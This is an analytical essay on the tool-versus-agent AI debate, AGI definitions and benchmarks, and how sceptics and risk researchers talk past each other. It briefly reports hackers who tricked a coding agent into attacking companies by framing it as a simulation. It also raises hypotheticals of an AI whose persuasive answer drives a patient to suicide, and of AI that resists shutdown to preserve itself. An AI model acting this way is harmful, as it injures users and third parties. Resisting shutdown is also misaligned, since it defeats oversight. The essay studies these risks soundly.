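In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can check every possible plan. If a plan has twenty steps and each step has ten options, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than three thousand years. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends both on what the user wanted and on which plans the search finds easily.

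A powerful search would also have to do much more than run through a list. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers worked for decades before they had a program that could solve any position in at most twenty moves. They had to study the puzzle's structure and write new software to exploit it. An AI would have to do the same to outdo humanity at such problems, so it would be doing research and running code it had written before it reached the `report` line.

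The report also raises the problem that people may not be able to check an AI's answers. When Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as promised. Yudkowsky suggested that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, the designers would demand plans that people can understand and add that requirement to the score.

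If somebody optimised how the program displays its answers, the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Karnofsky's sketch would not do this as it stands, because it scores the mayor's options and then displays the winner by a fixed procedure. Yudkowsky argues that somebody would have to optimise the display as well, since a fixed procedure would produce something nobody could read.

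Karnofsky answered in the comments that software makers solve this problem all the time. Nobody could follow a raw dump of Google Maps's calculations, but the map makes the result clear. He proposed running a powerful planner without any way to carry out its plans, examining what it printed, adjusting the planner, and repeating until the plans looked safe. He thought this was better than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

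Yudkowsky was not convinced that mapping software is a good guide to how a more advanced AI would work. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could explain why it recommended a given film. An AI that displays its plan also has to leave some details out. It might propose a way to free up storage on everyone's computers without mentioning that the plan deletes their music, because nobody had told it that music matters.

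Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually waits for approval. A computer reallocates its memory without approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook these programs because they mainly notice software they interact with directly. He did not say that human approval was worthless, but he admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what it achieves.

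### From answering to acting

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls guessing that AI experts were unworried because they had something like the tool–agent distinction in mind, a guess he dropped as he got to know the field. In his longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he recalls sensing that AI researchers were largely uninterested in the problem or reluctant to discuss it, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss it. He also gives two technical reasons for changing his mind. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work, seemed to make an agent easier to build than a tool. Neural networks made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. He still thought tools had some potential.

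The first general systems that the public used only answered questions. The original ChatGPT, released in 2022, took in text and produced text. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an April 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gave Karnofsky credit for roughly foreseeing this. It gave Gwern more credit, because people were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, judged both camps "fairly wrong". The commenter thought the models were far more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic", and was surprised by the combination.

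That judgement was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date. A chat program shows a language model's text to a person. An agent program runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. The agent program is very nearly Tallinn's master program, and its basic loop is short enough for one programmer to write.

The Claude models that run Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also answer questions in an ordinary chat window. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code users spent an average of twenty hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

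Users can set Claude Code to ask for approval before each action or to act without asking, so the choice between reporting and executing is now a setting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that the share rises as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in the same study, the longest stretches of unsupervised work lasted more than forty minutes.

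Tallinn was right that the conversion would be easy and that people would want it, contrary to Karnofsky's claim that no reasonable person would be tempted. The usage figures are weaker evidence for Tallinn's explanation, a race between rival owners, because they would look much the same if programmers merely disliked clicking "approve". They also fit Karnofsky's prediction that people would drop steps of human review as they came to trust the AI. Experienced users approve less but interrupt the agent more often, as Digital Watch notes, so they haven't simply stopped watching. The figures don't show whether their trust is justified, and they come from Anthropic's study of its own product.

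Most of this activity is in software, where people can usually test a change and undo it. Elsewhere the same models still work mainly as tools, so Karnofsky's default picture is still partly accurate. His separation of calculation from execution also still holds, in the sense that a model's text has no effect until a person or a program acts on it.

Karnofsky's program would go through a list of actions and print a score for each. A language model normally proposes one action, and if the user asks why, the explanation is more text from the same network. Karnofsky's mayor could compare the predicted results of the river wall and the forest, and much of the tool's safety came from that comparison. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that this comparison would be easy to provide.

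Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about understanding what the user wants, which he had listed among the things that nobody knew how to build. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a language model told to fill a cauldron would probably do so without flooding the room, which older thought experiments had treated as a serious difficulty. But a model that understands a request may still not act on it reliably. Yudkowsky's main claim, that a powerful enough search would be dangerous even if it only produced answers, remains untested because engineers connected language models to other software before any answer-only system became better than people at planning in general.

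Tallinn's dilemma needs a small correction. The chatbots of 2023 were not narrow, but they were bad at long tasks, which limited the harm they could do as agents. That weakness has been shrinking. The Decoder cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, could complete half of a set of tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

Answering and acting are different, but the difference lies mostly in what people connect to the model, which they can change in an afternoon. Connecting a model to tools also weakens Karnofsky's contrast between misuse and a machine that acts on its own, since a malicious user no longer has to carry out the plans by hand. A model's good record at answering questions is only limited evidence of how it will perform as an agent. If a chatbot suggests a command that would delete the wrong folder, a careful reader can catch the mistake, but an agent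 with automatic approval may delete the folder before anyone reads the command.

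## Are today's language models still narrow?

In 2011, Karnofsky, Tallinn, Bostrom and Yudkowsky could all take it for granted that existing AI was narrow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared that year's programs to bees and beavers. Many older arguments about risk rest on this premise. If every existing system is narrow, nobody has yet seen the feared kind of AI, and the good behaviour of existing systems is poor evidence of how that kind would behave.

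The premise that today's language models are narrow is hard to reconcile with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. An Anthropic engineer gave the model an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), it divided the work among more than 1,000 subagents and after eight days had a system that starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and a login screen. A similar team of subagents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model also worked with a circuit-board company on three electronic devices, all of which ran without electrical changes, and Anthropic credits it with solving two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity.

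Anthropic also claims that the model is better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robots on a public test with a simulated two-armed robot.

A company chose these examples to promote its product, and they don't show how often the model fails. But it is hard to name one task, or a small family of tasks, that includes all of them.

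Another example comes close to Byrnes's test, in which a general system has to *build* something that folds proteins. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, developed a method for predicting the protein shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The method was accurate for 28 of 34 shells. No chess program could have attempted this, though it is a single case in a field where AlphaFold had already shown that computers could do such work.

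### Three systems on two scales

Researchers have tried to replace the choice between "narrow" and "general" with something more exact. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sorted systems into a grid. One column is for narrow systems and the other for general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows compare a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill:

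- Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as a pocket calculator's software.
- Level 1, "emerging", means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "competent", means at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, "expert", means at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "exceptional", means at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "superhuman", means better than everyone.

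Morris and colleagues rated a general system by the level it reached on *most* tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT could write a short essay at the competent level, but it was unreliable at mathematics and facts, so they called it an "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" was the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it.

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded generality from G.0 to G.5. A G.0 system has no ability at all. A G.1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game, and a G.2 system has mastered a closely related set, such as board games. A G.3 system covers several domains that call on different abilities, a G.4 system covers most domains of human thought, and a G.5 system covers all of them. Kasirzadeh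 and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's driverless cars at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

| System | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Narrow, level 4 | G.1 |
| AlphaFold | Narrow, level 5 | G.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General, at least level 1 | G.3 or G.4 |

Morris and colleagues placed AlphaGo and AlphaFold on their own scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed AlphaGo on theirs. The other placements are based only on the descriptions in their papers. AlphaFold fits awkwardly on the second scale, which is for agents, because it takes no actions.

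It is easy to place Fable 5.2 in the general column but hard to assign it a level. It plausibly outperforms most skilled adults in programming and mathematics, but a Competent AGI (level 2) must do so on most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of those. The definition also includes learning new skills. The case for level 2 is good if a skill counts as learnt when the model can use it within one conversation, but much weaker if the skill has to last.

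### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To avoid having to list every task, it tests ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from a century of test results. The paper gives each ability a weight of 10 percent and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

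| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

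The total score rose by 30 points in two years, but the model that could do all the mathematics in the test still could not store a new memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is one reasonable choice among several. They also warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem by changing how the abilities combine. In people, an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the others, so a high score in mathematics should not fully make up for an inability to store memories. The paper raises each ability's score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which is 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. When *p* is ½, the scores fall to about 15 and 49 percent. As *p* approaches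 0, both fall to zero, because both models scored zero on storing memories. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how much a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, takes a similar approach. It builds on the 2023 levels with its own list of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. Such profiles are harder to summarize in a headline, but they show which abilities are missing.

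### Do unrelated abilities rise together?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something more specific than having many skills. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is a statistical summary of that tendency. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

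He had complete results for 19 models on five tests, which covered general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. With the tests rescaled to have equal variance, a single weighted sum accounted for 90 percent of the total variance. The usual figure for people is between 40 and 60 percent.

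Much of that 90 percent probably comes from the choice of models. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so scores on different tests would be correlated even if the abilities were unrelated. Children aged five to fifteen would show the same pattern in arithmetic and the long jump, because older children are better at both. Krakauer acknowledges the problem and also cites a larger analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the main factor accounted for about 66 percent.

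Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. The figure fell to 64 percent among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. With only four models, the main factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, because four models can differ in at most three independent ways. Krakauer calls the result provisional, and it is too weak to show that generality is declining.

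Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same type, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for tests of different types. The models' different release dates inflate these figures, but the small drop for tests of different types is hard to explain if each ability improves entirely on its own.

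This pattern is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests into one score. When models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch AI can work out how hard the tests are relative to one another. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. How much ability a point represents is less clear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

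The correlations also don't explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and companies pay for the work.

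A second, smaller pattern in the data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Some models are unusually good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that fit this pattern best are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently did not spread to mathematics. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and other researchers have found different ones. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, similar studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities, partly because they used different models and too narrow a range of tests.

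Which world we live in matters for safety because, in a deep world, a company that trains a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at deceiving people too. In a contingent world, dangerous skills would mostly appear where somebody had worked on them or on similar skills. Fable 5.2's progress with unfamiliar robot tasks looks like evidence for the deep world, but outsiders can't tell how similar its training was to those tasks.

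### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's success rate to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to an hour of human work, which the model may finish in minutes.

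In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon, meaning the task length at which a model fails half the time, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR also said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the data.

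Most of METR's tasks involve software, so its results are better evidence of depth than of breadth. They show that models have largely overcome the 2023 chatbots' weakness at long tasks, but not that anyone can leave a model alone with a two-day job, because a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to what Wang and Goertzel meant by coping with fundamentally new areas. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July.

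In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. A long game produces more text than a model can easily take into account at once, so something has to decide what to keep. The standard harness does not depend on any one company's tools, and the other used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

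The lower figure is fairer for a contest between companies. The higher one seems more relevant to what Astra can do in the world, because users will choose whatever harness works best. Using a harness is not cheating, just as it is not cheating for a person to take notes during a long game. But the model and the harness achieved the 99.9 percent together, so calling the model itself "general" credits it with part of what OpenAI's engineers did. With either harness, the rise from 0.5 percent in six months makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what was in their training data.

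### Where the models still fall short

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call Astra's context management a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to hide a weakness. The most common example is giving a model without lasting memory an enormous amount of text to reread. They argue that this is slow, expensive and likely to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

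Fable 5.2's operating system is a partial counterexample, since the agents worked for eight days. Their shared memory was presumably the growing codebase, which any agent could read and test. This works well for programming because the code contains most of what a newcomer needs to know, whereas a nurse or a diplomat learns a great deal that is never written down.

Other evidence suggests that learning from experience remains a weakness. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with practice, and reported that they struggle to. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out later, so the result may already be out of date.

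Better test scores also don't always make a noticeable difference to ordinary work. According to Mediasat, Fable 5.2 beat Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on nearly every test the company ran, yet Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. thezvi agrees that the new model is not appreciably better for most purposes. Price may partly explain the recommendation, and many everyday tasks are too easy to show a difference between the models. But tests also come with clear instructions and a right answer, while much of an office job is finding out what the problem is. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests, which raises scores more than ability.

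### Has AGI arrived?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its rivals were already artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definition rests on breadth, and these models could discuss a huge range of subjects, work in many languages, handle more than text, and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth isn't enough. A model can attempt any mathematics problem and still often get the answer wrong.

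That reply was strong against GPT-4 but is much weaker against the models of late 2026. Even so, some admirers of these models stop short of calling them AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original academic research. He then called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. He was judging it by its usefulness across difficult work.

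On the other side, Hendrycks and colleagues used the well-educated adult as their standard and concluded in October 2025 that GPT-5 was far from AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Jaan Tallinn and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that even Astra was an AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* in the newspaper Expansión. He had earlier defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Reliability matters most in this definition, because one astonishing success does not make up for many careless mistakes.

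Marcus also proposed five practical tests for AGI in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem seems to pass the last test, at least for one very hard proof. Its operating system boots, but that is a much lower standard than having no bugs. Nobody would yet trust it to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, though Morris and colleagues would exclude cooking because it is a physical skill.

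*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Morris and colleagues' levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' psychological approach, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on learning new skills in particular would need to be reviewed after Astra's results. But better evidence alone would not settle whether current systems are AGI, because the definitions measure different things.

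Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this point mathematically. He measures a system's generality as its average performance over a set of tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up, under stated limits on computing power, time and outside tools. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of programming tasks and 30 percent of tasks that depend on what happened last month. If nine tasks in ten are programming, its average is 84 percent. If only half are, the same model averages 60 percent. Majumdar concludes that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks and the limits.

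This is logically correct, but it may exaggerate the practical difficulty. People who ask about AGI usually have in mind the work that humans do, and a system that did nearly all of it well would count as general under any sensible weighting. The weights matter now because current models are much better at some tasks than others. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected people to disagree about even the year AGI arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

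### Broad, but is it the feared kind?

Unlike AlphaFold, a leading language model of late 2026 is not narrow in any useful sense, though it counts as an AGI only under some definitions. Narrowness is therefore no longer a good reason to treat the record of existing AI as irrelevant to AGI. That record might still be irrelevant if today's models lack some other property that makes the feared AI dangerous, such as lasting learning or long-term goals of their own.

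The breadth of today's models also doesn't show that general AI has arrived and is harmless. Breadth is only one of the properties that worried people, and tests of breadth are a poor guide to the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents separately for autonomy, effect on the world, and complexity of goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on all three. Waymo's cars are less general than either chatbot but have more autonomy and a greater direct effect on the world. A label based only on generality would miss these differences.

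Hendrycks and colleagues likewise separate AGI from several kinds of dangerous AI that might come before or after it. One could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks, another could acquire resources and defend its own existence, and a third could do all the research needed to build its successor. A system could plausibly carry out such cyberattacks while failing their memory test. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers attacked seven companies with the help of Cursor, a programming agent, after persuading it that it was taking part in a simulated break-in. The hackers set the goal, and the agent was capable enough to do the damage.

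## Do sceptics and risk researchers mean different things by "AI"?

A newspaper could report that AI helped hackers attack seven companies and, on the next page, that AI might exterminate humanity. The hackers used a programming agent that already exists, while the warning is usually about a system that nobody has built. A reader who doesn't notice the difference may dismiss the warning as silly, or think the programming agent is an imminent threat to humanity.

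Dahlgren's *AI is not AI is not AI* quotes a thought experiment about the word "AI" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bikes and spacecraft. People argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their car dealers to ask when the new models will arrive.

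The people arguing about the environment are talking past each other. Each side may be right about the vehicle it has in mind, and they could clear up the confusion by asking what the other side means. The customers have made a different mistake, called equivocation, which a person can make alone. It means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not.

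A sceptic about AI risk would equivocate by arguing as follows:

1. AI is brittle, and often fails when a task changes slightly.
2. Nothing so brittle could threaten humanity.
3. Therefore AI is no threat to humanity.

The first line is about programs that people have tested. The conclusion only answers the warnings if it is about the system in the warnings. A worried person could make a similar mistake:

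1. AI could end humanity.
2. There is AI in your phone.
3. Therefore, to protect humanity, we must act on what is in your phone.

Here the first line is about a future superintelligence, while the AI in the phone sorts photographs and finishes words.

We can expose both mistakes by replacing "AI" with a full description each time. The sceptic has then shown only that today's brittle programs are no threat, and must add that the feared system would be brittle too. The worried person must add that the program in the phone will turn into the feared system or help people build it. Either addition could be true, and people can honestly disagree about both. Accusing someone of equivocation therefore settles the argument only if they cannot supply and defend the missing premise.

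### What machine-learning researchers thought the worried had got wrong

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research. The five possible answers ranged from "almost entirely" to "hardly at all". Another question asked researchers to describe the most important misunderstandings in their own words. Each researcher received a random subset of the survey's questions.

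Of the 118 people who answered the multiple-choice question, most thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings, according to Grace (2017). Seventy-four also described a misunderstanding, and the survey team sorted their answers into categories. These were the most common, apart from a miscellaneous group of 12:

| What the worried get wrong | People, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away AGI is at the present rate | 13 |
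| They think AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| They overestimate the state of the art in some other way | 10 |
| They underestimate the distance to generality and open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| Fiction influences them too much | 7 |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |

Three of the categories are versions of the view that AI is less advanced than worried people think, and Grace thought they were basically the same. They have 32 entries between them, but some answers counted towards several categories, so between 13 and 32 of the 74 people (18 to 43 percent) held this view.

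According to Grace's summary of the answers, AI looked impressive in a few examples, but those examples were a large fraction of everything it could do, and it often failed at slight variations on them. Even building a machine that could go out into the world and live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. On this view, human-level AI would have to be general, and nobody knew how to make general AI.

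These researchers distinguished existing programs from AGI and accused worried people of confusing the two, so they weren't committing the brittle-AI fallacy. They claimed that AGI was very far away, which is an empirical claim.

But the survey question was ambiguous. As Grace pointed out, "people's concerns" could mean the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry about machines that optimise for too few of the things we care about, or reporters' worry about killer sex robots. In the same survey, the median researcher gave AI a one in twenty chance of being extremely bad for humanity in the long run. Two thirds thought the problem Russell had described was at least moderately important, and nearly half wanted more safety research, while only 11 percent thought it already got too much priority. Because questions went to random subsets of respondents, these weren't necessarily the same people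 who blamed misunderstandings. Still, it seems likely that many of those who dismissed "people's concerns" were thinking of cruder ones than Russell's.

Grace also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. She had the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so when they meet someone who is worried, they naturally infer that this person expects dangerous AI soon. The two might agree on when dangerous AI will arrive but disagree about how early to start preparing.

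Even a careful definition didn't guarantee that people were answering the same question. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was an even chance of this within 40 years. Other respondents were asked first about particular occupations, then about the automation of all occupations. Their median was 90 years, although a machine that can do every task must be able to do every job. This 50-year gap is larger than many of the disagreements between sceptics and people worried about AI.

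Grace deferred to the researchers on the state of the art, and tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she might have thought. That was reasonable in 2017, but the forecasts now look too cautious for at least some uses of language. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was already writing competent short essays in 2023.

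### Acemoglu and Alexander

In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post that people should worry about the harm AI was already doing rather than about superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the article contained a bad inference, which he summarised as "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021). He compared it to saying that climate change is already causing hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

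A reader called Eugene Norman objected to Alexander's comparison with climate change. Climate change in 2100 will be a later stage of the same process as climate change now, but Norman denied that narrow AI leads to superintelligence, because there is "no becoming self aware in the algorithms". If the feared AI is a different kind of thing, the comparison fails, because harm from today's AI doesn't make harm from the feared kind more likely. But it doesn't make it less likely either, so the inference that Alexander attributed to Acemoglu fails even with Norman's premise added.

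Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that he didn't think self-awareness mattered. Even if you prove that a submarine doesn't truly swim, he said, it can still fire a nuclear missile at you. He also thought people were using "algorithm" to mean both the learning program that goes into training and the program for a particular task that comes out.

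His example of the finished product was an imaginary formula for deciding who gets parole, *c*² + 2*a* + 99999*b*, where *c* is the seriousness of the crime on a scale from one to ten, *a* is the offender's age, and *b* is 1 if the offender is black and 0 otherwise. The formula is monstrous, but it will never become superintelligent, and it makes no sense to ask it to play chess. The learning program behind AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It could not have learned to design rockets, because it could learn only games that it could play against itself. Alexander therefore thought generality was a matter of degree, and he expected learning programs to become more and more general.

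This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the parole formula that no AI could be dangerous. It doesn't show that learning programs will keep becoming more general until they reach the system researchers fear, and Alexander said he only expected this. He thought human motivation and attention were the part most likely to need a real breakthrough instead of steady progress.

It is less clear that Acemoglu made the mistake. In the abstract of his longer essay *Harms of AI*, reproduced by the blogger himaginary in *AIの害* (2021), he warns that AI *may* damage competition, privacy, consumer choice and democratic debate, and may lead to excessive automation that pushes down wages and fuels inequality, if companies go on deploying it as they do now and nobody regulates it. He also concedes that there is "no conclusive evidence" that the costs are imminent or substantial. Acemoglu was making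 a forecast too, so the dispute isn't simply one between present facts and future speculation.

Some of Alexander's readers proposed a better version of Acemoglu's argument. They argued that public interest in AI is limited, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment and autonomous weapons. If Acemoglu thinks these nearer dangers are bigger, he can fairly ask people to shift their attention to them. In Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander agreed that this might make sense, but asked whether people would accept the same argument about other pairs of worries.

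The improved argument is an explicit comparison of two kinds of danger, so it doesn't equivocate. It depends on whether worrying about one reduces the attention people give the other, and on which is worse. Alexander said in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that work on short-term and long-term alignment problems should go together. He then admitted that he found much of the research on narrow AI's risks unconvincing, but stressed that this was his own view and not the movement's. He and Acemoglu would probably have disagreed about priorities however carefully they had defined "AI".

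### Do risk researchers equivocate?

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) accuses people at AGI conferences of changing the subject without noticing. He describes a presenter who suggests that AI is disrupting the labour market less than expected, then answers the audience's questions as if it were destabilising the economy. He also says that experts treat progress in language models as progress in robust systems for analysis, and that discussions of risk tend to assume "all AI are LLMs" (large language models).

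The presenter's two claims could both be true if one was about AI now and the other about AI in ten years. But it would be a mistake to use the future disruption to justify a policy that only makes sense if the disruption has begun. Salvaggio doesn't say who the presenter was, so readers can't check for this mistake.

Salvaggio's main fear is that talk of AGI makes people trust systems that don't deserve it. A hospital manager might hear that AI is six to ten years away from superhuman ability and decide that this year's chatbot must be good enough to advise patients. The manager would be making nearly the same mistake as the person who wanted to save humanity from a phone. This danger is plausibly real, but Salvaggio's evidence is his experience at conferences, and he doesn't measure how often such talk has this effect.

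Salvaggio doesn't commit the sceptic's fallacy either, since he thinks AI is dangerous *because* it is brittle and people rely on it. His claim that the machine is "hopelessly stupid" is less well supported. Looking for glitches and finding them shows that they exist, but not how common they are. He also says that apparent improvements are often tricks of presentation, which is hard to reconcile with the models' rapid progress in 2026 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

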